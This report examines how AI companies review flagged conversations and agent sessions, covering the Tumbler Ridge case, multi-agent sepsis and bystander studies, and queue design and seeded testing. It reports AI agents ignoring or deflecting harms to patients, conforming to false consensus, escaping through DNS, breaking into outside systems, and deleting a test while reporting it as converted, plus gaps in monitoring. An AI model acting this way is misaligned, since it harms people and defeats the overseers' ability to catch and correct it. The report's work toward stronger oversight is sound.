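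By this formula, a company that pays for two human reviews gets the equivalent of about 1.8 independent reviews if the reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.1. If reading the same AI assessment raised the correlation to 0.6, the company would get the equivalent of 1.25. These correlations are hypothetical, but a company could measure its own by hiding the assessment from reviewers on a random share of flags whose correct answers it already knows.

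### Diffusion of responsibility in teams of AI agents

AI agents that divide a job among themselves can also fail when each leaves a problem to the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on a task about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had 400 patient records and had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat. The researchers tested the finished program on 100 other records, 28 of them from patients with sepsis.

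Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case of sepsis was fatal. The instructions set two goals: to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both, because catching 95% means treating at least 27 patients, at an average cost of $1,445 per patient, while the budget allows treatment for only 14. The agents knew both goals and had to choose which to give up. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the program caught.

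In one condition, a single agent did the whole job. In the other, a manager agent divided it into eight parts and gave each to a different coder agent. All nine agents ran on the same model and shared a folder of files, but the coders could not message one another. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. They also compared single agents with teams on a second task, building a program to recommend news articles. The more misinformation the program recommended, the lower the safety score. The table shows how many percentage points lower the teams scored on safety than single agents.

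| Claude model | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |

A gap of 59 points means the team's program missed about 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients. Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. In the sepsis task, two of the weaker models had almost no gap. A company therefore can't tell how a team will behave from tests of the same model alone, or from one test of a team on a different job.

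A lower safety score is not necessarily a mistake, because a program that treats fewer patients costs less, and the instructions also asked for low costs. Srinivasan and colleagues use the single agent's choice as the standard because it reflects what one fully informed decision-maker would do. It matters more whether the teams weighed the deaths against the cost or never checked for them. To find out, the researchers had another AI model, Sonnet 4.6, read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, seen that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it.

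Teams running on Mythos Preview did all three less often than single agents. Some agents saw the harm and ignored it, explained it away, or decided that another agent should deal with it. Across 1,054 runs covering all five models, single agents scored an average of 24.1 points higher than teams. Statistically adjusting for testing reduced the gap to 18.4 points, adding discovery reduced it to 16.8, and adding attempted fixes reduced it to 3.9. Together the three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap, or 79% for Mythos Preview alone.

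This is good evidence that neglect of the whole program was a large part of the problem, but it does not prove that neglect caused 84% of the gap. The researchers randomly assigned the arrangement but not the behaviours, so something else about a run might have influenced both the testing and the score. The AI model that labelled the transcripts also had access to each run's final result, which could have biased its labels. Its instructions were to ignore the result and support every label with a quotation, which should limit any bias but does not rule it out. On the news task, the three behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap, and even that could have been chance, so diffusion of responsibility explains the sepsis result much better than the news result.

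The cause may also differ from the one in human bystanders. A person who hears a seizure and waits for someone else to help has no assigned job as an excuse, but each of the coders had one and tended to stay within it. Srinivasan and colleagues note that this can be sensible, since developers train agents to follow instructions closely and an agent that rewrites its colleagues' work uninvited could do harm. But if every agent stays within its job and no job covers the whole program, none of them checks whether the program kills patients.

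### What helped the teams

Srinivasan and colleagues tried several changes to the teams. Peer review did not reliably help, whether the coders reviewed one another, each coder had a separate reviewer, or the manager reviewed everything. Coders could not finish their parts without approval, so the reviews did take place. Telling the reviewers to test how each part affected the safety of the whole program did not reliably help either. These results suggest that a company may not fix a divided process by adding another check to each piece.

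Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole program's safety did not reliably close the gap. Having the manager appoint one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any coder's files, worked better. In the sepsis task, having a lead raised the safety score by 26 points on average, although the benefit varied across models. About three-quarters of the gain was associated with more testing and with finding and fixing more problems.

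Before dividing the work, the manager could also write a document setting out what safety required. This added 15 points on average, but it hardly changed how often agents tested the program or noticed harm. It seems to have made their individual decisions more cautious. Using the lead and the document together worked best, adding 32 points. In the sepsis task, this brought teams on every model up to roughly the single agent's level of safety. In the news task, teams came within a few points of the single agent on every model except Opus 4.6, where they remained 8 points behind.

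A smaller test on consulting proposals gave a similar result. An AI judge rated proposals from teams running on Opus 4.1 as less ethical than a single agent's, but rated them as more ethical than the single agent's when the team had an independent ethics lead. Teams with both an ethics lead and a safety document did better still.

All these agents were Claude models, and each team ran on a single model, so other models or mixed teams may behave differently. They were also building software and writing proposals, not reviewing flags. The closest equivalent in review is a long agent session that a company splits among several AI reviewers, with one reading the code changes, another the network traffic and a third the messages to the user. Each might correctly find nothing wrong in its part while none of them notices that the agent deleted a test and then reported it as converted. The results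 are a good reason to give one reviewer the whole session. They are much weaker evidence about a queue in which each AI reviewer handles complete flags alone.

### Is there a bystander effect in AI reasoning?

Shehata and Li (2026) claim more broadly, in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, that AI models put in less effort when they believe others are involved. They tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 22,500 trials. Each model had to find an identification code by following three linked facts through a long computer log full of irrelevant entries. Every prompt opened with a wrong code, presented as a preliminary guess. The surrounding text came from three public test sets, but the models did not have to solve the original problems.

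The models worked alone in every trial, but some prompts stated that up to five named AI auditors would check the answer and correct any errors. Prompts that named two or more auditors added that they had already agreed unanimously on the wrong code, while prompts that named only one gave no hint of its opinion. The table shows how often some of the models found the right code.

| Model and source of surrounding text | No auditors | One | Two | Three | Five |
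|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, software problems | 100% | 97% | 23% | 30% | 37% |
| GPT-5.4, research questions | 100% | 96% | 43% | 50% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4, conversations | 98% | 25% | 9% | 9% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, research questions | 97% | 95% | 59% | 76% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, research questions | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These effects are large, but the method does not support the name. The number of auditors and the false consensus both changed between one auditor and two, so a drop at that point can't show that the number mattered. Only the comparison between no auditors and one isolates the presence of another reviewer, and there accuracy changed by at most four percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of model and text. Shehata and Li themselves attribute the collapse to the expected consensus rather than the mere presence of others.

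In most of the affected combinations, accuracy was lowest with two auditors and recovered somewhat with three or five. If the models were leaving the work to others, larger groups should have given them more reason to do so, and accuracy should have kept falling. However, the mix of auditors also changed with their number, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of group size.

Conformity explains the results better than loafing does. The models saw a wrong answer from the start and almost never adopted it when no auditors were involved, but some adopted it once the prompt attributed it to a group. On software problems with two auditors, GPT-5.4 answered with the wrong code in 74% of trials, although its written reasoning often cited facts that led to the right one. Loafing doesn't explain why a model would do the work and then report the group's answer. *Social Dynamics as Critical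 Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026), which studies how mistaken peers sway a single AI agent, treats the influence as social pressure.

One result does not fit this explanation. When the surrounding text was conversations, a single auditor cut GPT-5.4's accuracy from 98% to 25%. The model adopted the wrong code in only 7% of those trials and mostly gave no clear response to it. It may have left the work to its auditor, but this result appeared in one of nine combinations, and the models' written reasoning there was too brief to show what they had done.

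The eight stable combinations are mildly encouraging, because an AI reviewer that expects one later check is in the same position as a model in the one-auditor condition. But in most cases the models started close to 100%, and a task that easy might not reveal a small loss of effort. A better test would give AI reviewers hard flags, vary only how many other reviewers they expect to check the same flags, and measure how many problems they catch and how much of each transcript they open.

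The experiment is still a useful warning that a prompt mentioning two earlier dismissals could lead some models to dismiss a flag even after they have found the deleted test in the record of changed files. A company can easily prevent this by leaving earlier verdicts out of the prompt, and it can check whether its chosen model is affected. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was unaffected in all three settings, including the conversations, where it found the right code only about half the time and so had room to get worse.

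## What is known about human review of flags at AI companies?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both described how people review flags, but they explain the stages of a review better than how reviewers divide the work. The decision outsiders know most about is OpenAI's choice in June 2025 to ban a user's account without telling the police. Eight months later, the user killed eight people.

### Flagged conversations at OpenAI

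OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes what happens to a flagged conversation. Classifiers, blocklists and other automated tools flag activity that may break the company's rules. Trained reviewers then read the exchange, the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They can find a violation, escalate the case, dismiss it or lower its priority.

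OpenAI aims to cut off a user's access immediately after a verdict that the user's conduct calls for a ban. This target doesn't cover how long a flag waits for a reviewer before the verdict. OpenAI also does not explain whether anyone returns to flags whose priority has been lowered, which have not been dismissed and may still need a verdict.

A small number of cases with signs of serious real-world harm go to investigators, who use structured criteria to assess the risk more thoroughly. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation indicates an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". As in a security operations centre, the investigators depend on the first reviewers to recognize which cases to send them.

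The first reviewers can ban accounts as well as pass cases on. In *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*, Al-Sibai quotes an earlier OpenAI post about "a small team" with this authority. Neither that passage nor the 2026 description specifies how long a flag waits, how many people read it, or who is responsible for it until it is closed.

It is also unclear who makes the final decision to call the police. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that the investigators and the legal department report to him and that they define and apply the standards for calling the police (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). This does not show who decides a case when the two teams disagree.

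The priority score from Anthropic's self-assessment monitor helps a reviewer choose which flag to read first, but it doesn't determine who will read a flag or how soon.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | OpenAI's software flags a user's account, about a dozen employees discuss it, and the company bans the account without telling the police |
| 10 February 2026 | The user kills eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself |
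| 26 February 2026 | OpenAI tells the Canadian government that it would now report such an account |
| 23 April 2026 | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, writes a letter of apology to the town |
| 2 September 2026 | Thirty people who were at the school sue OpenAI and Altman, joining seven families who sued in April |
| 21 September 2026 | British Columbia announces its own lawsuit |

A user described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days, according to *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation. OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to Canada's AI minister that the account went to human review after software detected it. The purpose of the review was to decide whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to refer the account to the police.

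OpenAI decided that the user had broken the rules but that a referral was not justified. A spokeswoman told the Journal that reporting required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had not identified credible and imminent planning, based on what it could see at the time.

After the ban, the user opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI's system for catching returning offenders missed. The company discovered the account only after her name became public, and then shared it with the police.

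In his letter, Altman wrote that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) notes that the letter did not mention the employees who had wanted to report the account.

### Did leaders overrule the reviewers?

According to The Decoder, some employees saw the conversations as a warning of real violence and urged senior management to contact the police, but management decided against it. The Next Web also reports that leaders overruled staff. *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) instead reports that the dozen employees debated the matter and decided not to alert the authorities.

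All three articles draw on the same Journal investigation, so agreement between two of them is not independent confirmation. Whether employees or managers made the decision still matters. If the employees reached it themselves, the people closest to the evidence judged it insufficient, but if managers overruled them, the outcome depended on who had the authority to decide.

The September lawsuits allege more specifically that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The plaintiffs allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy under Chris Lehane, then overruled the investigators. One complaint alleges that Lehane or someone in his chain of command made the decision and that Altman ratified it. It alleges this "on information and belief", meaning that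 the plaintiff believes it but does not claim to know it first-hand.

OpenAI disputes this. Kwon told NPR, which published Bond's article, that Lehane had no part in the original decision and that the investigators do not report to him. Kwon also denied that politics or public relations played a role. The parts of his statement that Bond quotes don't address whether the investigators recommended a report, so someone other than Lehane could still have overruled them.

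The lawsuits also concern more than the review. The seven families who sued in April accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the shooting as well as failing to warn the police. British Columbia's complaint concerns the failure to notify the authorities, according to *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Moon, 2026).

In September, OpenAI asked the American court to dismiss the victims' cases. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the company argued courts in British Columbia should hear them because the witnesses and records are there. This dispute over where to hold a trial does not establish what happened inside the company in June 2025.

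### Was it a coordination failure?

The reported facts do not fit the usual pattern of neglect in a shared queue. About a dozen people discussed the flag, and some pressed for action, whereas many of the students in the seizure experiment sat and waited. Unlike the students, who could get help without anyone's permission, the OpenAI employees who wanted to call the police seem to have needed approval from someone more senior.

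The employees had apparently noticed the warning signs and seem to have disagreed about whether those signs met the company's threshold, so the case also doesn't look like one in which two reviewers read carelessly because each relied on the other. For example, if someone describes a shooting in detail without naming a place or a date, one reviewer may consider this a credible threat, while another may think that without a date it cannot be imminent.

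OpenAI's later changes support this explanation. O'Leary wrote that the company had made its criteria more flexible because a user who doesn't discuss "the target, means, and timing" of an attack might still pose an imminent risk. She also wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under the new criteria, so according to the company, a different threshold would have changed the outcome. A system for claiming flags would not have changed it, nor would adding reviewers who lacked the authority to make a report.

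A coordination problem could still have contributed. Some of the dozen employees may have kept quiet because colleagues had already objected, or the person who made the decision may have read a summary instead of the conversations. Many people can also take part in a discussion without any of them being responsible for the result. Internal messages would help settle this, particularly if they showed who made the decision and what that person had read.

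The killings also don't prove that the old threshold was wrong overall. The public knows about this account because of what its owner later did, but it doesn't know how many similar accounts OpenAI banned or what became of their users. Suppose that one in 500 of those users would go on to attack someone. If OpenAI reported them all, 499 of every 500 reports would be about people who would never attack anyone. That might be worthwhile if it saved lives, but the police, rather than OpenAI, would have to handle the false alarms.

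Even a report to the police might not have prevented the attack. The Next Web points out that nobody can know whether the RCMP would have acted on it, or whether Canadian law would have allowed the police to intervene based on the conversations.

### Old flags under new rules

OpenAI's change of criteria also raises the problem of what to do with flags that reviewers have already closed. O'Leary wrote on 26 February that the company had worked with outside experts on the new criteria "several months ago". If those criteria took effect before 10 February, then for a time OpenAI would have reported the account if it had just been discovered, but did not because reviewers had already dealt with it.

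The exact dates of OpenAI's changes are uncertain. Global News asked the company for them and got no answer. O'Leary's letter does not mention any new review of older flags. In March, Canada's AI minister asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged over the previous year and decide whether to refer each one to the RCMP (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*).

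Unclear ownership could have mattered most in this part of the case. A reviewer who closes a flag has finished with it, and the people who later rewrite the rules may assume someone else will check the old cases. It is not publicly known whether that happened at OpenAI. Rereading a year of flags would also take a lot of work, although a company could start with the accounts it had banned for violence.

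O'Leary's letter also promised that OpenAI would set up a direct point of contact with Canadian police, improve its detection of banned users who return, and periodically reassess the thresholds of its automated systems. A contact point could speed up a referral that OpenAI has decided to make, but it would not have helped in June 2025, when the company decided against making one.

CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, describes reported talks about having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations and decide whether they warrant a report. This could give OpenAI's managers less control over the decision, but the experts would still see only the conversations that OpenAI's software and reviewers had selected. The letter does not specify who would have the final word if the experts and the company's staff disagreed.

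OpenAI made its changes voluntarily. In April 2026, Canada had no law requiring AI companies to report threats they found on their services, according to The Next Web, so the company could change its threshold again.

### Flags about the companies' own agents

A company has more freedom to act when the flag concerns one of its own agents, because it can stop the agent without banning a customer or deciding whether to call the police. It may still be slow to stop the agent, even if someone reviews the flag quickly.

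*AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to an OpenAI report on an agent that reached an external chatbot through DNS, the system computers use to look up internet addresses. OpenAI's monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The company stopped the run about two and a half hours after that.

The wait for a reviewer was therefore about 2% of the time between the flag and the stop. Measuring just the first three minutes would make the response look excellent, which could happen in a security centre that stops timing a case when it escalates it. The times alone don't explain the delay. The reviewer may have needed two hours to understand the session or had to find someone with the authority to end it, or the company may have let the agent run while it investigated. OpenAI also chose to publish this one incident, and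 its usual response could be faster or slower.

Anthropic's figures come from a different stage of the process. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes in an appendix how the company monitors its internal use of AI. A commentary on it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), explains that a second automated stage filters out false alarms and leaves about 50 agent sessions a week for people to read. The readers are researchers in AI control, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems that might be untrustworthy. The monitoring does not cover all agent use.

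People read about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, based on Pistillo and colleagues' count. The automated filter's accuracy therefore probably matters more than how the researchers share their work. Suppose that 100 of the week's 100,000 flags are real problems and that 20 of those are among the 50 that people read. One reader who catches 80% of the problems they see would find 16. Two such readers working independently would find about 19 between them, but neither would see the other 80.

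Fifty sessions a week is about ten per working day, which might leave time for two people to read each one. The figure does not show whether two people do, how many researchers share the reading, or how long a session waits before someone reads it. Some sessions may take a researcher hours to read.

People can't review transcripts that a search misses. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how an early search of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases of the company's models breaking into outside systems. The search relied on AI agents and overlooked a set of transcripts in which the model had also had internet access. In August, Anthropic's staff came across this set while gathering material to share with METR, an organization that evaluates the risks of AI models. It contained a fourth incident, from January.

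The fourth incident came to light because the company was preparing to show its records to someone else. This is some evidence that outside checks are useful even when they are not designed to catch a particular mistake.

### What outside evaluators have found

METR has since assessed Anthropic's case that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

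They judged the monitoring unfavourably. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report led them to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so an outsider who read only the public version would probably have too much confidence in it.

This finding is about the strength of the monitoring and doesn't show how well people review the flags. Monitoring can be weak because the software misses problems, a filter discards real ones, or people misjudge those that remain. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They did not watch the researchers read flagged sessions or test them with planted cases.

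Anthropic also had the right to redact the review or block its publication. It made no redactions, and METR did not change any conclusions during that process. The larger limitation is that the evaluators had to rely on what Anthropic had written about itself.

METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot assessment of the risk that agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could operate outside their developers' control. It is relevant to how Google oversees its own agents, but it is not evidence of how Google's staff handle flagged conversations with users, which involve different decisions about privacy, bans and the police.

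*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that a METR staff member also spent three weeks during those months looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring. The tester found several new ones, and Anthropic has fixed some of them. This was a more direct test than reading a report, but it tested the monitoring system rather than human review. Reviewers could still dismiss real problems even if a company fixed every weakness in its software.

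In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to publish measures of how well it oversees its agents. It also plans to have independent evaluators from several organizations work inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices and report incidents. With that access, they could also learn how long flags wait, who is responsible for them, and how many seeded cases the reviewers catch.

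## How can a review queue be designed and tested to prevent these failures?

Once a company has decided how to divide its reviewers' time, it can build checks into the queue to measure how long flags wait and how many problems reviewers miss. It can do this without outside evaluators.

### Three ways to spend 1,200 reviews

In the running example, five reviewers have time for 1,200 reviews a day in total, and ten of the 1,000 daily flags are real problems. A reviewer who checks a real problem confirms it 80% of the time. Suppose that reviewers' mistakes are unrelated and that the company counts a problem as caught if any reviewer confirms it.

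Reviewers who pick at random without claims catch about 6.2 of the ten problems, as before. The probability that all 1,200 picks fail to catch a particular problem is (1 − 0.001 × 0.8)^1200, or 38%.

If every flag gets one review, the group catches eight of the ten problems. The other 200 reviews can be blind second reviews of randomly chosen flags. On average, these cover a fifth of the two missed problems, or 0.4, and catch 80% of that, or 0.32, which brings the total to about 8.3.

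The company could also review 600 flags twice and leave 400 unseen. The 600 flags contain six problems on average, and two reviewers together catch 96% of them, or about 5.8.

| Use of the 1,200 reviews | Problems caught | Problems nobody looked at | Harmless flags confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random picking without claims | 6.2 | 3.0 | 112 |
| One review each, plus 200 random second reviews | 8.3 | 0 | 117 |
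| Two reviews each for 600 flags | 5.8 | 4.0 | 113 |

Double review catches the fewest problems, slightly fewer than a queue with no organization. It would still catch fewer than single review if the reviewers were more skilled. For any detection rate d, reviewing every flag once and 200 of them a second time catches 12d − 2d² problems, while reviewing 600 flags twice catches 12d − 6d², which is 4d² fewer.

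### When second reviews should follow risk

These totals are based on every flag being equally likely to be real and equally harmful if missed. A second review is then only a fifth as likely to catch a problem as a first review. So rereading a flag is a better use of time than opening an unread one only if the flag already read is more than five times as risky, counting both the chance that it is real and the harm it could do. If illness cuts the team to 960 reviews in a day, the company should therefore give up most second reviews before leaving ordinary flags unread.

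People who label data for training AI models face the same choice between labelling new items and checking old ones. *Active learning with label quality control* recommends labelling more items while few have labels, and checking existing labels once there are enough.

After every flag has had its first review, the company can rank the remaining work by risk. The Swedish breast-screening trial sent only examinations with a risk score of 10 out of 10 to two radiologists, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

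A score can also identify verdicts that are probably wrong. In *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2022) ranked images for relabelling by how strongly a model disagreed with the existing label. In simulations with everyday photographs and chest X-rays, this corrected labels up to four times as effectively as choosing images at random. If it were also four times as effective for flags, the 200 second reviews would catch, on average, about 1.3 of the two missed problems instead of 0.32.

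But their score also ranks an image lower when the model rates it as ambiguous, because ambiguous images need several opinions before a majority forms. That makes sense when the goal is to correct as many labels as possible. In a review queue, it would push the hardest flags to the bottom, where reviewers already tend to leave them.

The company should pick the flags for some second reviews at random, perhaps 50 of the 200. Otherwise it learns nothing about misses among the flags it scores as safe.

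Second reviews find more problems but also add false alarms. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms, in which first readers found 616 cancers. Blind second readers recalled 612 more women and found another 82 cancers, so each extra cancer came with between six and seven false alarms. In the running example, each extra problem found comes with about 56 false alarms, largely because reviewers wrongly confirm one harmless flag in ten. Lowering that rate would greatly reduce the false alarms that second reviews add.

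### From arrival to closure

The following procedure combines the remedies for the failures in earlier sections. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Step | Failure it addresses | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Merge duplicate flags | Several reviewers investigate one event | A wrong merge can hide a separate problem |
| 2. Assign an owner | Everyone expects a colleague to act | Someone has to maintain a rota and cover absences |
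| 3. Show who has claimed the flag | Two reviewers read it at once | The whole team has to use the same tool |
| 4. Let the claim expire | An abandoned flag stays locked | A slow reviewer may lose the flag halfway through |
| 5. Return the flag to the queue | An abandoned flag drops out of sight | The next reviewer has to start again |
| 6. Send selected flags to blind second review | The first reviewer missed a problem | Two minutes each, plus more false confirmations |
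| 7. Escalate to a named recipient | Each team thinks the other has the case | Specialists lose time to interruptions |
| 8. Record the closure | Reviewers confirm a problem and nobody fixes it | The owner has to check that the fix happened |

A flag's owner can let any free colleague review it. Each of the five reviewers would own 200 flags a day, which is too many to watch one by one. But most flags will close within minutes, so the software needs to alert an owner only when a flag stays open past a time limit.

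When a flag returns to the queue, the previous reviewer's notes could save the next one time. Notes about facts, such as where to find the record of changed files, are safe to pass on. An opinion about whether a deletion was harmless would influence the next reviewer, so the software should hide it until she has given a verdict.

### How long a claim should last

A claim that never expires can lock a flag for days if the reviewer goes home and forgets it. A very short time limit can keep long flags, the ones reviewers most want to avoid, from ever getting a verdict. In the earlier variation with 20 long flags a day, each long flag took 20 minutes to read. With a ten-minute limit, every one of them would return to the queue half-read, and the next reviewer would run out of time at the same point.

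The limit should therefore depend on the length of the transcript, and a reviewer who needs longer should be able to renew the claim with a click. Software that detects inactivity is less reliable, because a reviewer may be working outside the queue. In the survey by Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, more than 84% of Reddit moderators said they at least sometimes left the queue during a review to look for context. A reviewer searching a code repository might likewise appear idle.

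If a reviewer finishes a flag after her claim has expired and a colleague has started on it, the software should keep both verdicts and record a collision. It should also count how often claims on each flag expire. A flag that two people have claimed and abandoned is probably hard, so its owner should escalate it instead of waiting for a third volunteer. This count would not include reviewers who skip a hard flag without claiming it, unless the software also records who opened the flag.

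### Checking that an escalation arrives

Naming a recipient helps only if the message reaches the right person. In *Improving follow-up of abnormal cancer screens using electronic health records*, Singh, Wilson and colleagues (2009) investigated why doctors at a Houston veterans' hospital often failed to respond to tests that found blood in a patient's stool, a possible sign of bowel cancer. The hospital's software was supposed to alert the patient's primary care doctor to every positive result.

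When laboratory staff couldn't tell which doctor had ordered a test, they entered one of their own colleagues as the person responsible. They expected the software to notify the patient's doctor as well, but a wrong setting prevented this, and more than a third of positive results went only to the laboratory. Of these, 29.9% had no follow-up within 30 days, compared with 4.5% of the other positive results.

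After the hospital corrected the setting, the figure for the affected group fell to 5.4%. Follow-up of the other alerts did not improve over the same period, so the corrected setting is the likely cause, although the groups were small (117 affected alerts before the change and 55 after). Every alert had a named recipient throughout, so a company that checked only whether its flags had owners would have missed the fault. A company could find a similar fault by sending test escalations along every route and confirming that the intended person receives them.

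A named reviewer will sometimes be away. In *The frequency of missed test results and associated treatment delays*, clinicians rated several ways to prevent missed test results. They gave the best score to a standard procedure for handling results while the responsible clinician is away, narrowly ahead of electronic confirmation that someone had reviewed the result. These ratings are opinions, and the study did not measure whether either procedure reduced missed results.

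For the last step, a useful record includes what happened, which rule applied, who acted and when the owner checked the result. Each event should have only one record. A Reddit moderator told Bajpai and Chandrasekharan that the log could hold three entries for the same item, which made it hard to see whether a user was a repeat offender.

### What the queue's own records can show

The age of the oldest unclaimed flag of each type shows which work reviewers are avoiding.

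The collision rate is the share of reviews in which someone works on a flag that a colleague already has open or has finished. Planned second reviews don't count as collisions. *Towards a Better Modqueue* (2024) makes the same exception for panels and juries, where the overlap is intentional. Reviewers notice only some collisions, so the software has to log when each person opens and closes a flag.

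Agreement between blind reviewers is harder to interpret. Two reviewers in the running example agree on about 819 of 1,000 flags. If each confirmed 107 flags at random, they would still agree on about 809, because both would dismiss most of the list. Even very high agreement could mean that both reviewers are relying on the same AI summary, or that the second can see the first's verdict after all.

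Reviewers who confirm flags at similar rates may be confirming different flags. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* reports on 401,682 women in England. At first screenings, the first reader wanted to recall 9.6% of women and the second 8.9%, but after arbitration 7.5% were recalled. The first reader was therefore overruled on recalling at least 2% of these women. A company learns more by reading the cases where reviewers disagreed than by tracking the overall rate, because those cases show which rules are unclear and which kinds of evidence reviewers overlook.

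### Testing reviewers with seeded cases

None of these records shows how many real problems reviewers miss. Seeded cases do.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, showed why the test should run in the ordinary queue. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 normal ones into the daily work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. They replaced names and dates of birth with invented ones and kept the results out of official records. No radiologist reported noticing that a case was a test.

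At work, the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the images showed cancer, they missed 12%. Of the 15 cancers that the group had missed at work, all six readers found seven in the laboratory.

Evans and colleagues attribute the difference to the rarity of cancer in daily work. The laboratory differed in other ways too, since the readers knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. But *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment that also points to rarity. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. A company that tests its reviewers in a special session full of real problems will probably overestimate how well they perform in daily work.

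For the same reason, it should not add too many seeded cases. Ten a day would take the team only about 20 minutes to read, but they would double the share of real problems from 1% to 2%, which may make reviewers more alert. This helps if the company keeps seeding, but the measured catch rate will then overstate the rate for a queue without seeded cases.

The company needs roughly 250 cases, or 25 days at ten a day, to estimate a catch rate of about 80% to within five percentage points. Estimating an individual reviewer's rate to within ten points would take about six weeks at two cases a day, so a manager should not judge anyone on one bad week.

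### What airports have learned

Airports have run seeded tests on a large scale for years. Threat-image projection is software that inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into X-ray images of passengers' bags. It keeps security officers alert and records how many of the pictures they spot. At many European airports, officers who score too low must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

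The European Union (2015) set rules for these systems that would suit a review queue. The software must not warn officers that a test image is coming, and it must tell them afterwards whether they caught it. Each officer logs in with a personal identifier, and the system must be able to store individual results for at least 12 months. Where a test uses a picture of a whole bag, the library should be large enough that an officer doesn't see the same picture twice in a year.

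Realistic tests are difficult to make. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 officers rated 600 test images from a European airport and judged that 34% contained visual faults or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images of loose items in a tray and 8% of images of bags. Officers at the airport normally caught 88% of test images, but that figure may overstate how well they would find a weapon that someone had tried to hide.

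Transcripts that an AI model invents for testing might have similar giveaways. Reusing real incidents with the names, dates and file names changed, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms, would be safer. The company also has to make sure that a confirmed seeded case doesn't lead to a real ban or a call to the police. If nobody reveals a seeded case until it reaches the specialist, it tests the handover as well as the first review.

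Test results are of little use unless someone analyses them. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that American airports submitted incomplete results every year from 2009 to 2014, and that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) did not analyse them nationally. When the TSA did so in 2017, it concluded that the tests kept officers vigilant but were too random to help design training. A company that wants to know whether its reviewers need training on deleted tests or on chemistry questions should seed the queue with enough examples of each.

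The TSA also ran covert tests in which people carried forbidden items through checkpoints. In 2015 it concluded that earlier results from one of these programmes were unreliable and probably too favourable, and it later hired a contractor to run independent checks. A review team's manager has a similar interest in good scores, so someone outside the team should run the seeded tests.

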